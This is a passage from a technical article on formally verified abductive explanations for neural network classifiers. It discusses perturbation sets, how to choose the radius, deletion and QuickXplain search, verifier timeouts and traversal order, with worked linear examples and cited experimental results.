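3. Let the left-out word's vector take any value between these limits, independently in each coordinate.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and the three closest words are at (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). The smallest box around these words is the unit square, which includes the corner (1, 1), where there is no word. The smallest convex region around them is a triangle that covers less than half of the square. La Malfa and colleagues use the larger box because verifiers can handle it more efficiently.

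The extra points don't weaken the guarantee, because a prediction that holds throughout the boxes also holds for every way of replacing the left-out words with their neighbours. With 20 left-out words and k = 15, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ such texts, far too many to test. But the extra points can lengthen the explanation. If the only adversarial example is at (1, 1), the word has to stay in the explanation, even though no text produces that vector.

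Wu and colleagues call this perturbation set discrete because it starts from a finite number of words. But it is continuous under La Malfa and colleagues' definition, since the words only determine the edges of the box.

La Malfa and colleagues preferred boxes because they found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and because verification was faster. For some texts, computing an explanation with ε-balls was infeasible. They are right that k is easier to interpret, because anyone can print the 15 nearest neighbours of "compelling" and judge whether they are reasonable replacements, whereas a radius in an embedding offers nothing similar to inspect.

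A fixed k, however, can allow mild changes to one word and severe changes to another, because a word with distant neighbours gets a large box. The neighbours also depend on the embedding. In an embedding trained on the sentiment task, like that of La Malfa and colleagues, the neighbours of "boring" are likely to be other negative words, whether or not they mean something similar, and the box may not reach "exciting".

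The choice of allowed changes can determine whether a decision counts as biased. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if an allowed change to protected words alone, such as people's names, can alter it. They report one such decision on a film review with k = 27 and another with k = 375. The second box encloses 375 words, so it extends much further from the original name, and the adversarial example inside it may not resemble any name. I would want to see an actual replacement word that alters the prediction before calling the network biased on that evidence.

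### Numerical outputs and chosen rival classes

The definition so far assumes that the classifier returns a class. If a network returns a number instead, almost any change to the input alters the output slightly, so requiring the same output would make nearly every explanation trivial. Wu and colleagues therefore add a tolerance δ and require |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ, where f is the network's output. Setting δ to 0 gives the usual condition for classes.

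They apply this to a network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, using a wing camera image reduced to 27 × 54 greyscale pixels. The tolerance δ is measured from the network's estimate, which may be wrong. In one of their images, the true distance is 1.75 metres and the estimate is 1.55 metres. With a δ of 0.1 metres, the guarantee would keep the estimate between 1.45 and 1.65 metres, a range that excludes the true value.

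A user may also care about only one kind of error, such as a network reading a stop sign as a speed limit. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) proves a guarantee against a single rival class. It requires the lowest possible score of the original class to stay above the highest possible score of the rival when the free features move by at most ε. This is easier to satisfy than the full condition, but a third class could still overtake the original.

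### Brightness, rotation and occlusion

Distance balls are convenient, but they are a poor model of most real disturbances, such as camera tilt, changes in lighting and objects that block part of the view. Recent work on verification includes such changes. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) tests images of handwritten digits under rotations of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10%, brightness changes of up to 1%, and changes confined to patches of 2 × 2 pixels. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes non-uniform occlusion, where each covered pixel can take its own value within a limit, from uniform occlusion, where all covered pixels take the same value. Uniform occlusion allows far fewer images, which helps make verification less complex.

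Both papers are about whether a network is robust, and neither computes explanations. Explanations computed over their perturbation sets can be correct but useless when one quantity controls many pixels. Suppose the allowed changes add the same amount t to every pixel, and some allowed t alters the prediction. Holding a single pixel at its original value forces t to be 0, which leaves only the original image. Every pixel is then an abductive explanation by itself, so an image with 784 pixels has 784 one-pixel explanations.

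Non-uniform occlusion avoids this problem, because holding one covered pixel fixed leaves the others free to change. Uniform occlusion only partly avoids it, because if we hold a black background pixel fixed, any patch that covers it has to be black.

Unless an explanation is empty, its guarantee over an l∞ ball of radius 0.05 doesn't cover a brightness change across the whole image, even though the ball contains every uniform change of up to 0.05. The guarantee assumes that the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a change across the whole image alters those pixels too. Wu and colleagues suggest that, with ε at 5%, the position estimate in their taxiing example will stay within the tolerance under modest changes such as different brightness due to the weather. Verifying that would take a separate robustness check in which all the pixels change together.

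### Changing concepts instead of pixels

Another option is to choose different features, ones whose changes mean something to a person. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that pixels are the wrong level for the people who read explanations. They study networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts learned from training images. Their explanations place conditions on the resulting similarity scores, and the guarantee covers every image that meets those conditions.

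In their example, a network classifies a bird as a royal penguin because the prototype for a royal penguin's beak has the highest score, 8. That score alone doesn't guarantee the classification, because another image could have the same beak score but higher scores for two emperor penguin prototypes, and the network would classify it as an emperor penguin. In the original image, the second-highest score is 3, for an emperor penguin's neck patch. From the weights in the example, we can work out that fixing both scores guarantees the classification if the remaining scores lie between 0 and 3, because the emperor penguin's total then stays below the royal penguin's.

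*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" as features. The allowed change is to erase a concept from the network's internal representation of the image. With n concepts, there are 2ⁿ combinations of kept and erased concepts. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every combination that keeps the whole set. For some images of ships, {harbour} is an explanation.

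Checking all the combinations quickly becomes impractical, so Canizales and colleagues assume that if the network keeps its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change that prediction. They can then test whether a set of concepts is sufficient by running the network once with all the other concepts erased. They support the assumption with experiments but don't prove it for every image. If it fails, a set can pass the test even though erasing some combination of the other concepts changes the prediction. Erasing one concept may also change the strength of others. The explanations are easier to read than lists of pixels, but their guarantee covers changes inside the network, which may not correspond to any real image.

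## Setting the size of the allowed changes

After choosing a distance, we must choose the radius ε, which can completely change the explanation. For the toy classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva, the explanation went from empty to trivial as the radius grew from 0.3 to just above 2. A useful radius has to lie between the values that produce these two results, and those values depend on the classifier, the input and the distance.

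### Empty at one end, trivial at the other

When the explanation is empty, as Wu and colleagues note, a meaningful one requires a larger radius.

An empty explanation means that the classifier is ε-robust at this input. This is a stronger guarantee than any non-empty explanation gives at the same radius, because it doesn't require any feature to keep its value. But an empty explanation doesn't distinguish between features, so a loan applicant learns nothing from it about why the bank approved her.

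The lower end of the range is the robustness radius, the largest radius at which the input has no adversarial example. For each feature, we then find the smallest change to that feature alone that alters the prediction. The upper end is the largest of these changes, and the explanation becomes trivial when the radius passes it. If some feature can never alter the prediction alone, the explanation doesn't become trivial at any radius.

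A change of size t in one feature has distance t under l₁, l₂ and l∞. The range of useful radii therefore has the same upper end for all three distances, which is why the toy classifier's explanation became trivial above 2 in every case. The lower end differs because an l∞ attack can change every feature by the full radius, while an l₁ attack has to divide the radius among the features. As a result, the range for an l∞ bound is never narrower than the range for an l₁ bound.

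### A linear classifier with four weights

Suppose a linear classifier has weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the features can take any real value, and the instance has a margin of 5. Under an l∞ bound of ε, a set of free features can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of their weights. The features can stay free as long as this product is at most 5.

With all four features free, the weights add up to 10, and the prediction is safe up to a radius of 0.5. Holding feature 1 fixed reduces the total to 6 and raises the safe radius to 5/6. Holding features 1 and 2 fixed reduces the total to 3 and raises the radius to 5/3. With features 1, 2 and 3 fixed, only feature 4 is free, and the prediction is safe up to a radius of 5. Above 5, each feature can change the prediction on its own.

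These sets show how the smallest explanation grows, but there are usually other explanations too. The table lists them all, and each range in it includes its upper end but not its lower end.

| Radius | All explanations | Smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | empty | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.556 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1 |
| 0.556 to 0.625 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 |
| 0.625 to 0.714 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | 1 |
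| 0.714 to 0.833 | {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} | 1 |
| 0.833 to 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} | 2 |
| 1 to 1.25 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3, 4} | 2 |
| 1.25 to 1.667 | {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} | 2 |
| 1.667 to 2.5 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} | 3 |
| 2.5 to 5 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 |
| above 5 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 4 |

At a radius just above 0.5, holding any single feature fixed is enough to stop an attack, even feature 4, which has a weight of 1. The same is true of the toy classifier at small radii. As the radius grows, the other features can change enough for an attack to succeed even when a feature with a small weight is held fixed.

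The other distances give different thresholds for the same classifier. This table shows the largest radius at which each set is sufficient:

| Features held | l₁ | l₂ | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.25 | 0.913 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 1.667 | 1.336 | 0.833 |
| {1, 2} | 2.5 | 2.236 | 1.667 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The range of useful radii runs from 0.5 to 5 under l∞ but only from 1.25 to 5 under l₁. If all the weights are equal, the l₁ range disappears. The worst l₁ attack then changes a single feature by the full radius, and every free feature works equally well, so the explanation jumps from empty to trivial as the radius grows. With 784 equally weighted pixels, the upper end of the range is 28 times the lower end under l₂ and 784 times under l∞.

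All of these thresholds are proportional to the margin, so an applicant with a margin of 0.5 instead of 5 reaches each one at a tenth of the radius. At an l∞ radius of 0.6, the applicant with a margin of 5 has three one-feature explanations, while the applicant with a margin of 0.5, whose largest threshold is 0.5, has a trivial one. An applicant with a margin of 50 has an empty explanation at the same radius. A single radius therefore produces short explanations only for applicants at a suitable distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes.

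### How explanations change as the radius grows

In the four-weight example, the size of the smallest explanation never falls as the radius grows. The same is true for every classifier and every distance. If X is a smallest explanation at radius η and ε < η, then X is also sufficient at ε, because every input within ε of the instance is also within η. The smallest explanation at ε therefore has at most as many features as X.

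The same argument gives some further results:

- A feature that belongs to every explanation at one radius belongs to every explanation at any larger radius, because the single-feature change that makes it necessary is still allowed.
- Every explanation at η contains an explanation at ε, which we can find by removing features that are no longer needed.
- As long as the smallest size stays the same, no new smallest explanations appear. In the table, the one-feature explanations go from four to three, two and finally one, and only the heaviest feature is left.

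However, an explanation at the smaller radius need not be part of any explanation at the larger one. For the four-weight classifier, {2, 3, 4} is an explanation at radius 1.1, but the only explanations at radius 1.5 are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and neither contains {2, 3, 4}. A program that looks for subset-minimal explanations could return {2, 3, 4} at 1.1 and {1, 2} at 1.5, which is a shorter explanation with a stronger guarantee. A drop in a plot of explanation size against radius therefore isn't necessarily a bug. The size can't drop if the program finds a smallest explanation at every radius.

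The number of explanations can also fall as the radius grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never decreases. Their two-feature classifier has two explanations, {1} and {2}, at radius 0.5 but only one, {1, 2}, at radius 1.

The smallest explanation at one radius can share no features with the smallest explanation at another. Suppose a classifier adds up a separate contribution from each of three features, and the instance has a margin of 1. At a small radius, changing features 1, 2 and 3 can lower the score by at most 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, so {1} is the smallest. At a larger radius, the effect of feature 1 has levelled off at 0.8, but features 2 and 3 can now lower the score by 1.1 each. Both must be fixed, and feature 1 can be left free, so the only explanation is {2, 3}. This complete switch can't happen in a linear classifier with unlimited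 feature ranges, because every feature's effect grows in proportion to the radius and their order of influence stays the same.

### Measurements on additive models

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) measured how explanation size depends on the radius for neural additive models. These models pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results, so features contribute separately but not necessarily in proportion to their values. Each small network in the study had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units.

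The datasets were Breast Cancer (30 features), CREDIT (20 features) and FICO HELOC (23 features). The last two are about whether people repay loans. Bassan and colleagues averaged over 50 samples for each setting and used an l∞ bound to limit changes to the normalised inputs. The table gives the mean number of features in a smallest explanation, plus or minus the standard deviation.

| Radius | Breast Cancer | CREDIT | FICO HELOC |
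|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 ± 4.24 | no average | no average |
| 0.1 | 4.45 ± 3.98 | 1.79 ± 1.07 | 2.77 ± 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 6.29 ± 3.50 | 2.80 ± 2.07 | 3.88 ± 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 9.76 ± 2.75 | 3.76 ± 2.62 | 5.59 ± 1.80 |

The average explanation length roughly doubles between radius 0.1 and 0.5 on all three datasets. Because the program computed smallest explanations, the increase can't be due to an unlucky traversal order. The explanations are still fairly short at 0.5, with about a third of the features on Breast Cancer, a fifth on CREDIT and a quarter on FICO HELOC.

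The averages leave out samples with trivial explanations. At radius 0.01, too few non-trivial samples remained on CREDIT and FICO HELOC to calculate an average. Most of the excluded explanations there were almost certainly empty. If they had contained every feature at 0.01, they would still have done so at 0.1, but at 0.1 enough samples had short explanations to calculate an average. "Trivial" in that paper therefore seems to cover both empty explanations and those that contain every feature.

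If the filter was applied separately at each radius, the rows also describe different groups of inputs. An input whose explanation is empty at 0.1 and has one feature at 0.2 is counted only at 0.2, where it lowers the average. An input whose explanation becomes trivial drops out, which also lowers the average. For a fixed group of inputs, explanations may therefore grow faster than the averages in the table.

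The number of features in an explanation varies widely, especially at small radii. On the Breast Cancer dataset at radius 0.01, explanations average four features, but the standard deviation exceeds the mean, so the average poorly predicts the size of any particular patient's explanation.

### From a small radius to the whole feature space

The largest radius used for the additive models was 0.5, but another experiment compared a small radius with no distance limit. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models that also include a small network for each pair of features. On a Heart Disease dataset with 13 features and 61 test patients, they computed explanations at an l∞ radius of 0.1 and then over the whole admissible space, where each continuous feature could take any value between its lowest and highest in the training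 data.

| Method | Radius 0.1 | Whole space | Patients solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| their method | 29.1% ± 14.4 | 61.2% ± 10.5 | 61, then 60 |
| removing features in a fixed order | 27.1% ± 10.3 | 53.5% ± 8.8 | 48, then 51 |
| removing the least sensitive features first | 34.2% ± 7.5 | 53.5% ± 7.5 | 11, then 13 |

The percentages are average shares of the 13 features. With the first method, removing the distance limit lengthened the average explanation from about four features to about eight. That still left out about five features, so the explanations did not generally become trivial.

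The first method's condition is stricter than ordinary sufficiency because it lets each part of the model use a different value for the same free feature. No real patient corresponds to these combinations, but guarding against them can add features to the explanation. Explanations from the other two methods, which use the ordinary condition, also grow, so the stricter condition doesn't explain the increase. The last row is weak evidence, however, because that method solved so few cases.

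Only five of the 13 features are continuous, and the wider range is defined only for those. It is less clear how a radius of 0.1 applies to the other eight, which are categories coded as whole numbers. If it applied literally, no category could change. But on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with two continuous and 11 categorical features, the average explanation at 0.1 contained 6.58 features. That is more than the two continuous ones, so some categories must have been free to change. Much of the difference in the Heart Disease comparison may therefore come from widening the five continuous ranges, with the categories already free at the smaller radius.

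Refaeli and colleagues also used the radius 0.1 on eight other datasets, and their results show that the radius is hard to interpret on its own. With their stricter condition, the average explanation contained 4.0% of the features on Breast Cancer and 64.9% on German Credit. The Breast Cancer figure has a standard deviation of 16.3 percentage points, about four times the mean. With 30 features, a spread this large requires more than half of the explanations to be empty and at least one to contain more than two-thirds of the features. The mean therefore doesn't represent the typical patient, whose explanation was empty.

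Results from different papers are even harder to compare. German Credit and the CREDIT dataset of Bassan and colleagues both have 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and may be the same data. Yet at a nominal radius of 0.1, the average explanation has about 13 features in one paper and fewer than two in the other. The papers differ in their models, their sufficiency conditions and their filtering of trivial cases, and perhaps also in their treatment of categories.

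Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use the radius in training. Their network learns to output a set of features with each prediction, and to keep that prediction when an adversarial attack moves the other features by up to the radius. Changing the radius therefore produces a different network, so the proof that smallest explanations never shrink as the radius grows doesn't apply. The sets have no formal guarantee, because the training uses attacks instead of a verifier.

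### Sweeping the radius

To avoid relying on a single arbitrary radius, one can compute the explanation at many radii and show how its size changes. For a single input, the size of the smallest explanation is a step function of the radius that starts at zero and never decreases. For the four-weight classifier, the steps occur at radii of 0.5, 0.833, 1.667 and 5.

We can also choose an explanation length that people can cope with and use the curve to find the largest radius at which an explanation of that length is guaranteed. For the four-weight classifier, the two-feature explanation with the strongest guarantee is {1, 2}, which holds up to a radius of 1.667. The guarantees for {1, 3} and {1, 4} hold only up to 1.25 and 1.

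Because of monotonicity, a set that is sufficient at one radius needs no further check at smaller radii. A program sweeping over several radii can therefore save work by starting from the largest and using each result as the starting point for the next smaller one. But this may miss the smallest explanation. For example, a program that starts from {1, 3, 4} at radius 1.5 can never reach {1, 2}, which is smaller and is sufficient at both 1.5 and 1.1.

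A curve averaged over many inputs hides the steps in the individual curves and can be misleading. If half the explanations are empty and the other half are trivial, the average length is half the features, which looks reasonable even though no input has an explanation of that length. It is better to show several individual curves, or to state the shares of inputs with empty and trivial explanations at each radius.

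Sweeping the radius shows how the classifier behaves, but not which changes matter. A long flat step in the curve shows only that the same number of features is enough over a wide range of radii, and none of those radii has to correspond to a realistic disturbance. Someone who has seen the curve could also pick the radius that gives the explanation they like best. For example, a bank that wants to keep "postcode" out of its explanations could search for a radius where it doesn't appear. Fixing the radius before looking at the results prevents this.

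### Using known measurement error

If we know how inaccurate the input data are, we can use that error to set the radius. For example, if reported incomes are accurate to within 600 euros and one unit of the scaled income feature represents 12,000 euros, the radius for income is 0.05. Features with different errors need different radii.

The same conversion helps to interpret a radius someone else has chosen. In the Heart Disease experiment, the continuous features were scaled by their standard deviations, so a radius of 0.1 allows changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If the patients' blood pressures have a standard deviation of 18 units, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1.8 units. For images with 256 grey levels scaled to the range 0 to 1, one level is about 0.004. A radius of 0.01 allows each pixel to change by up to two levels, while a radius of 0.003 includes no other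 image that could be stored in that format.

Many errors have no strict upper limit. If they are normally distributed, a radius of two standard deviations covers about 95% of the errors in one feature. But for 20 features with independent errors, the chance that all of them stay within that radius is only 39%, so a radius that seems large enough for one feature may be too small for the whole input. A radius of three standard deviations raises that chance to 95%.

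If the radius covers the known measurement error, a non-empty explanation also means that some error of the expected size could have altered the decision. Knowing the explanation's features exactly would rule this out. For the four-weight classifier with errors of up to 0.8, checking feature 1 carefully would be enough, and so would checking features 2 and 3 together. The user might choose whichever is cheaper to measure again. If the explanation is trivial, an error in any one unchecked feature could alter the decision, so every feature would have to be checked.

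For disturbances that aren't measurement errors, Wu and colleagues suggest choosing a radius for which the adversarial examples still come from the distribution of the input data. Otherwise, the guarantee also has to rule out absurd inputs, which can force extra features into the explanation. Bassan, Eliav and Gur similarly warn that combining some features of the original input with arbitrary values for the rest produces inputs unlike anything the network was trained on, which can distort the judgement of whether a set of features is sufficient.

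A radius alone can't ensure that the changed inputs are realistic, but we can inspect the adversarial examples. The method of Wu and colleagues produces one for each feature it keeps, showing how the prediction could change if that feature were also left free. If these examples look absurd to someone who knows the data, the radius is probably too large or the distance measure is unsuitable.

### Starting from the robustness radius

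When nothing is known about the errors, the robustness radius is a natural starting point. A program can find it by bisection, starting with one radius at which the verifier has proved robustness and a larger one with a known adversarial example, then repeatedly testing the midpoint. Ten tests reduce the uncertainty to about a thousandth of the original gap. If the verifier runs out of time on some tests, the program may find only a lower bound on the robustness radius.

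Just above this radius, the explanation is no longer empty, but under an l∞ bound it can be arbitrary. For the four-weight classifier, each of the four features is an explanation by itself at radius 0.51, and a program might return the least influential one. At twice the robustness radius, the smallest explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and at three times that radius only {1, 2} is left. It therefore helps to try a larger radius, or to check whether other explanations of the same size exist.

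Under an l₁ bound, the first explanation of this classifier is more informative. The first successful attack changes only feature 1, so {1} is the only explanation just above the robustness radius of 1.25.

Computing time may also limit how large a radius we can use. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* calls the bounded definition more feasible than the unbounded one, but larger radii tend to make verification harder. On FICO HELOC, the average time for one explanation of an additive model rose from 131 seconds at radius 0.1 to 318 seconds at 0.5.

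Setting the allowed change to a multiple of each input's robustness radius gives each input its own scale. In a linear classifier, this removes the effect of the margin. The applicants with margins of 0.5, 5 and 50 have robustness radii of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and their explanations are the same when the allowed change is twice the radius. This makes it easier to compare which features matter to each decision, but it hides how secure the decisions are. The first applicant's guarantee covers changes of up to 0.1 and the third's covers changes of up to 10, so each explanation needs its actual radius next to it.

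## Computing the explanation and finding out why it is large

Once we have chosen the perturbation set, a program can compute a bounded explanation by repeatedly querying a verifier. The explanation may be large because the prediction depends on many features within the chosen radius. It may also be large because the verifier ran out of time or the program tried the features in an unlucky order. In those last two cases, a shorter explanation with the same guarantee may exist.

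### Removing features one at a time

The standard method is deletion, which Huang and Marques-Silva adapt to bounded explanations:

1. Hold every feature at its value in the instance.
2. Free one feature, in addition to any that earlier steps left free.
3. Ask the verifier for an adversarial example in the perturbation set that changes only free features.
4. If one exists, hold the feature fixed again. If none exists, leave it free.
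5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had one turn.

The features still held at the end form the explanation. With m features, this takes m queries.

For the linear classifier with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a margin of 5, under an l∞ bound of 1.5, features can safely be left free as long as their weights total at most 5/1.5, or about 3.33.

| Feature tried | Free features | Total weight | Result |
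|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | adversarial example, hold 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | none, leave 2 free |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 5 | adversarial example, hold 3 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 4 | adversarial example, hold 4 |

The explanation is {1, 3, 4}. It is sufficient because the program frees a feature only after the verifier has proved that doing so is safe.

The final set X is also subset-minimal. Suppose feature i is in X. When the program tried to free i, the verifier found an adversarial example that agreed with the instance on every other feature held then. The program could only free more features after that, so this example also agrees with the instance on X without i. Therefore, X without i is not sufficient. One pass over the features is enough, and anyone who can run the classifier can use the saved adversarial examples to verify minimality.

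The argument for sufficiency requires the verifier to be right whenever it reports that no adversarial example exists. The argument for minimality requires it to answer every query and to report only real adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues call a verifier "sound" if it meets the first requirement, while Huang and Marques-Silva use the word to mean that the adversarial examples it reports are real.

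### Removing features in groups

Deletion needs 1,024 queries for 1,024 features, even if the explanation contains only one of them. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also adapt QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm for finding minimal conflicts among constraints. It first checks whether the prediction is guaranteed with no features held fixed. If it isn't, the algorithm splits the features into two halves and holds only the first. If that guarantees the prediction, a single query has eliminated the second half. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the second half in the same way to find which of its features are needed alongside the first half. It then holds only those features and searches the first half.

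If the only explanation is a single feature out of 1,024, QuickXplain finds it in 11 to 21 queries, depending on the feature's position. But if all m features are necessary, it takes 2m − 1 queries, almost twice as many as deletion. It therefore suits inputs with many features and short explanations. Even then, fewer queries don't always save time, because QuickXplain's early queries free half the features at once and can be much harder than deletion's first queries, which free only a few.

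VeriX+, a successor to Wu and colleagues' VeriX program, uses a binary search that tries to free blocks of consecutive features. According to *FAME*, this gives the same result as deletion but uses fewer queries.

### Why the bound makes this practical

A robustness verifier takes a network and a range for each input, and looks for an adversarial example within those ranges. We hold a feature fixed by setting both ends of its range to its value in the instance. Existing verifiers can therefore answer the queries above without changes, and any improvement in verification also speeds up explanation.

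Narrow ranges also make the queries easier to answer. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) behaves differently for positive and negative inputs, so an exact verifier may have to consider both cases for each unit. When the network's inputs can change only slightly, many units receive inputs of only one sign, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the approach on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five classes and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier formal methods could explain networks with only a few tens of ReLUs. For each network, they picked three random points and computed explanations at radii 0.05 and 0.1 with the verifier Marabou, allowing 4,800 seconds per query. They used deletion because QuickXplain would have needed more queries with only five features.

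Of the 135 explanations at each radius, 63 were empty at 0.05 and 30 at 0.1. Only one at 0.05 and two at 0.1 contained all five features. Computing an explanation usually took much longer at the larger radius. For one input, the explanation was empty at both radii, but computing it took 2.4 seconds at 0.05 and 37 minutes at 0.1.

The test shows that explanations can be computed for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, but each explanation needed only five queries. Explaining an image takes hundreds of queries, and in some of them hundreds of pixels are free to vary at once.

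### When the verifier doesn't answer

A program that keeps a feature after a timeout still returns a sufficient set, but the set may not be minimal. In the ACAS Xu test, at least one query timed out in 29 of the 135 runs at radius 0.1 and in 6 at radius 0.05.

The published tables list the number of timeouts next to the size of each explanation, and for 16 of those 29 runs the two numbers are equal. Every feature in those 16 sets is there because of a timeout, without an adversarial example to show that it was needed, so the true explanation could be empty. Someone who saw only the reported set, usually a single feature, might think it had decided the prediction.

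An incomplete verifier has a similar effect. Many of these verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer. This is fast, but the limits can be too loose to prove a true statement. The verifier then returns "unknown", and the program keeps the feature.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this lengthens explanations, using Marabou as the complete verifier and DeepPoly as the incomplete one. They also compared two traversal orders. They used a radius of 5% for MNIST, which has 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and 0.5% for GTSRB, which has 1,024-pixel images of traffic signs.

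| Verifier and order | MNIST pixels | MNIST seconds | GTSRB pixels | GTSRB seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete, by sensitivity | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| complete, random | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| incomplete, by sensitivity | 330.8 | 106 | 385.2 | 858 |
| incomplete, random | 467.4 | 100 | 400.2 | 816 |

On MNIST, switching to the incomplete verifier lengthened the average explanation by 83%, although the network had only two hidden layers of ten units. Using a random order as well made it about 2.6 times as long. The perturbation set was the same in all four cases, so the radius caused none of this increase.

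On GTSRB, the incomplete verifier added only 8% and saved no time. Wu and colleagues attribute the small difference to the smaller radius, at which bound propagation is often precise enough.

### Traversal order

In the four-weight example, trying the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives the explanation {1, 2} instead of {1, 3, 4}. Features 4 and 3 can both stay free because their weights total 3, but also freeing feature 2 or feature 1 would exceed the limit. Starting with the lightest feature leaves room to free two, whereas freeing feature 2 first uses most of the available margin.

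Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks with their sensitivity order. For each pixel, they measure how much the network's confidence in its prediction changes when they alter that pixel alone. For traffic signs, they set the pixel to zero. On MNIST, most background pixels are already zero, so they reverse the brightness instead. Measuring sensitivity takes only one extra run of the network per pixel, which is little computation compared with verification. They then try to free the least sensitive pixels first.

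They also computed explanations with 100 random orders for each of the first ten MNIST test images. The explanation from the sensitivity order was almost always smaller than those from random orders, and often much smaller. But it is not guaranteed to be the smallest, because changing pixels one at a time gives little information about their combined effect.

The ACAS Xu results show signs of the same problem. For at least seven inputs, the explanation at radius 0.1 had fewer features than the one at 0.05, with no timeouts at either radius. Since a set that is sufficient at 0.1 is also sufficient at 0.05, there was a shorter explanation at 0.05 that deletion did not find. In one case, deletion returned four features when two were enough.

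### Finding out which cause applies

To tell these causes apart, the program should record why it kept each feature:

1. If the verifier reports an adversarial example, run the original classifier on it and save it if the class really changes.
2. If the verifier times out or answers "unknown", mark the feature as unresolved.
3. After the pass, search for adversarial examples that change an unresolved feature together with the free ones. A fast attack may find one where the verifier didn't, because more features may be free by now.
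4. Give the remaining unresolved features to a complete verifier with a longer time limit, one at a time, and free each one that it proves safe.

The saved adversarial examples stay valid if step 4 frees more features, for the same reason that deletion gives a minimal set. So if a set has 300 features and 220 of them have a confirmed adversarial example, any explanation contained in that set has between 220 and 300 features. At most 80 of the 300 are there because of the verifier. For the 16 ACAS Xu runs above, the lower limit on the explanation's size is zero.

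If every feature has a confirmed adversarial example and the set is still large, the next thing to check is the traversal order. We can try the sensitivity order and several random ones, and keep the smallest set. If all the sets are about the same size, the order is probably not the cause, but this doesn't prove it.

Sometimes we can prove that no shorter explanation exists. By duality, every sufficient set must contain at least one of the features changed in each adversarial example. In the simplest case, a feature can alter the prediction on its own, so every explanation must contain it. More generally, if we find five adversarial examples that change non-overlapping groups of features, every explanation needs at least five features. In the four-weight example, changing feature 1 alone alters the prediction, and so does changing features 2 and 3 together. Every explanation therefore has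 at least two features, so {1, 2} is a smallest one.

These checks should come before attributing the explanation's size to the perturbation set and considering a smaller radius. Reducing the radius to fix a timeout would weaken the guarantee when a longer run might have been enough.

### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

For ReLU networks, deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers even a single query quickly in every case. Deletion needs m such queries, and Wu and colleagues give its running time as m times that of one query.

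Finding the smallest explanation adds a search over sets of features. An explanation with at most k features exists exactly when there is a set of k features such that, for all allowed changes to the others, the prediction stays the same. Questions with this "there is, such that for all" form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. For an image with 784 pixels, there are about 1.7 × 10³¹ possible sets of 15 pixels.

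A common approach uses duality to avoid trying every set. The program keeps a list of contrastive explanations and repeatedly does the following:

1. Find a smallest set that contains a feature from each contrastive explanation on the list.
2. Ask the verifier whether this set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
3. If not, reduce the adversarial example to a contrastive explanation and add it to the list.

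The set at which the program stops is a smallest explanation, because every sufficient set must contain a feature from each contrastive explanation. In the four-weight example, the program could add {1} to its list, then {2, 3}, and then try {1, 2} and stop. But the number of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, and step 1 is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues found that such methods often required too much computation for large networks and image inputs, so they settled for subset-minimal explanations and a good order.

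Additive models with two classes are an exception if each feature has its own range of allowed values. As in a linear classifier, the features contribute separately to the score, so their worst-case effects add up. We sort the features by the most that each can lower the score, then free them in increasing order, stopping before the total exceeds the margin. No other choice can free more features, because any k features can together lower the score by at least as much as the first k in this order.

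The neural additive models of Bassan, Elboher and colleagues have this structure, which made it feasible to compute smallest explanations. Verifying a single contribution involves only one small network with one input. In an ordinary neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so the amounts can't simply be summed, and sorting them no longer guarantees the smallest explanation.

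### Verifying a smaller network first

Another way to save time is to speed up each query. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* replaces the network with a smaller one by merging neurons that behave similarly within the perturbation set. For example, neurons whose outputs stay close to 1 can be merged into a single neuron. For each class, the smaller network returns a range that contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is also safe in the original network.

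If the ranges overlap, the program takes an adversarial example from the smaller network and runs the original network on it. If the original's class changes too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the overlap may come from the merging, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

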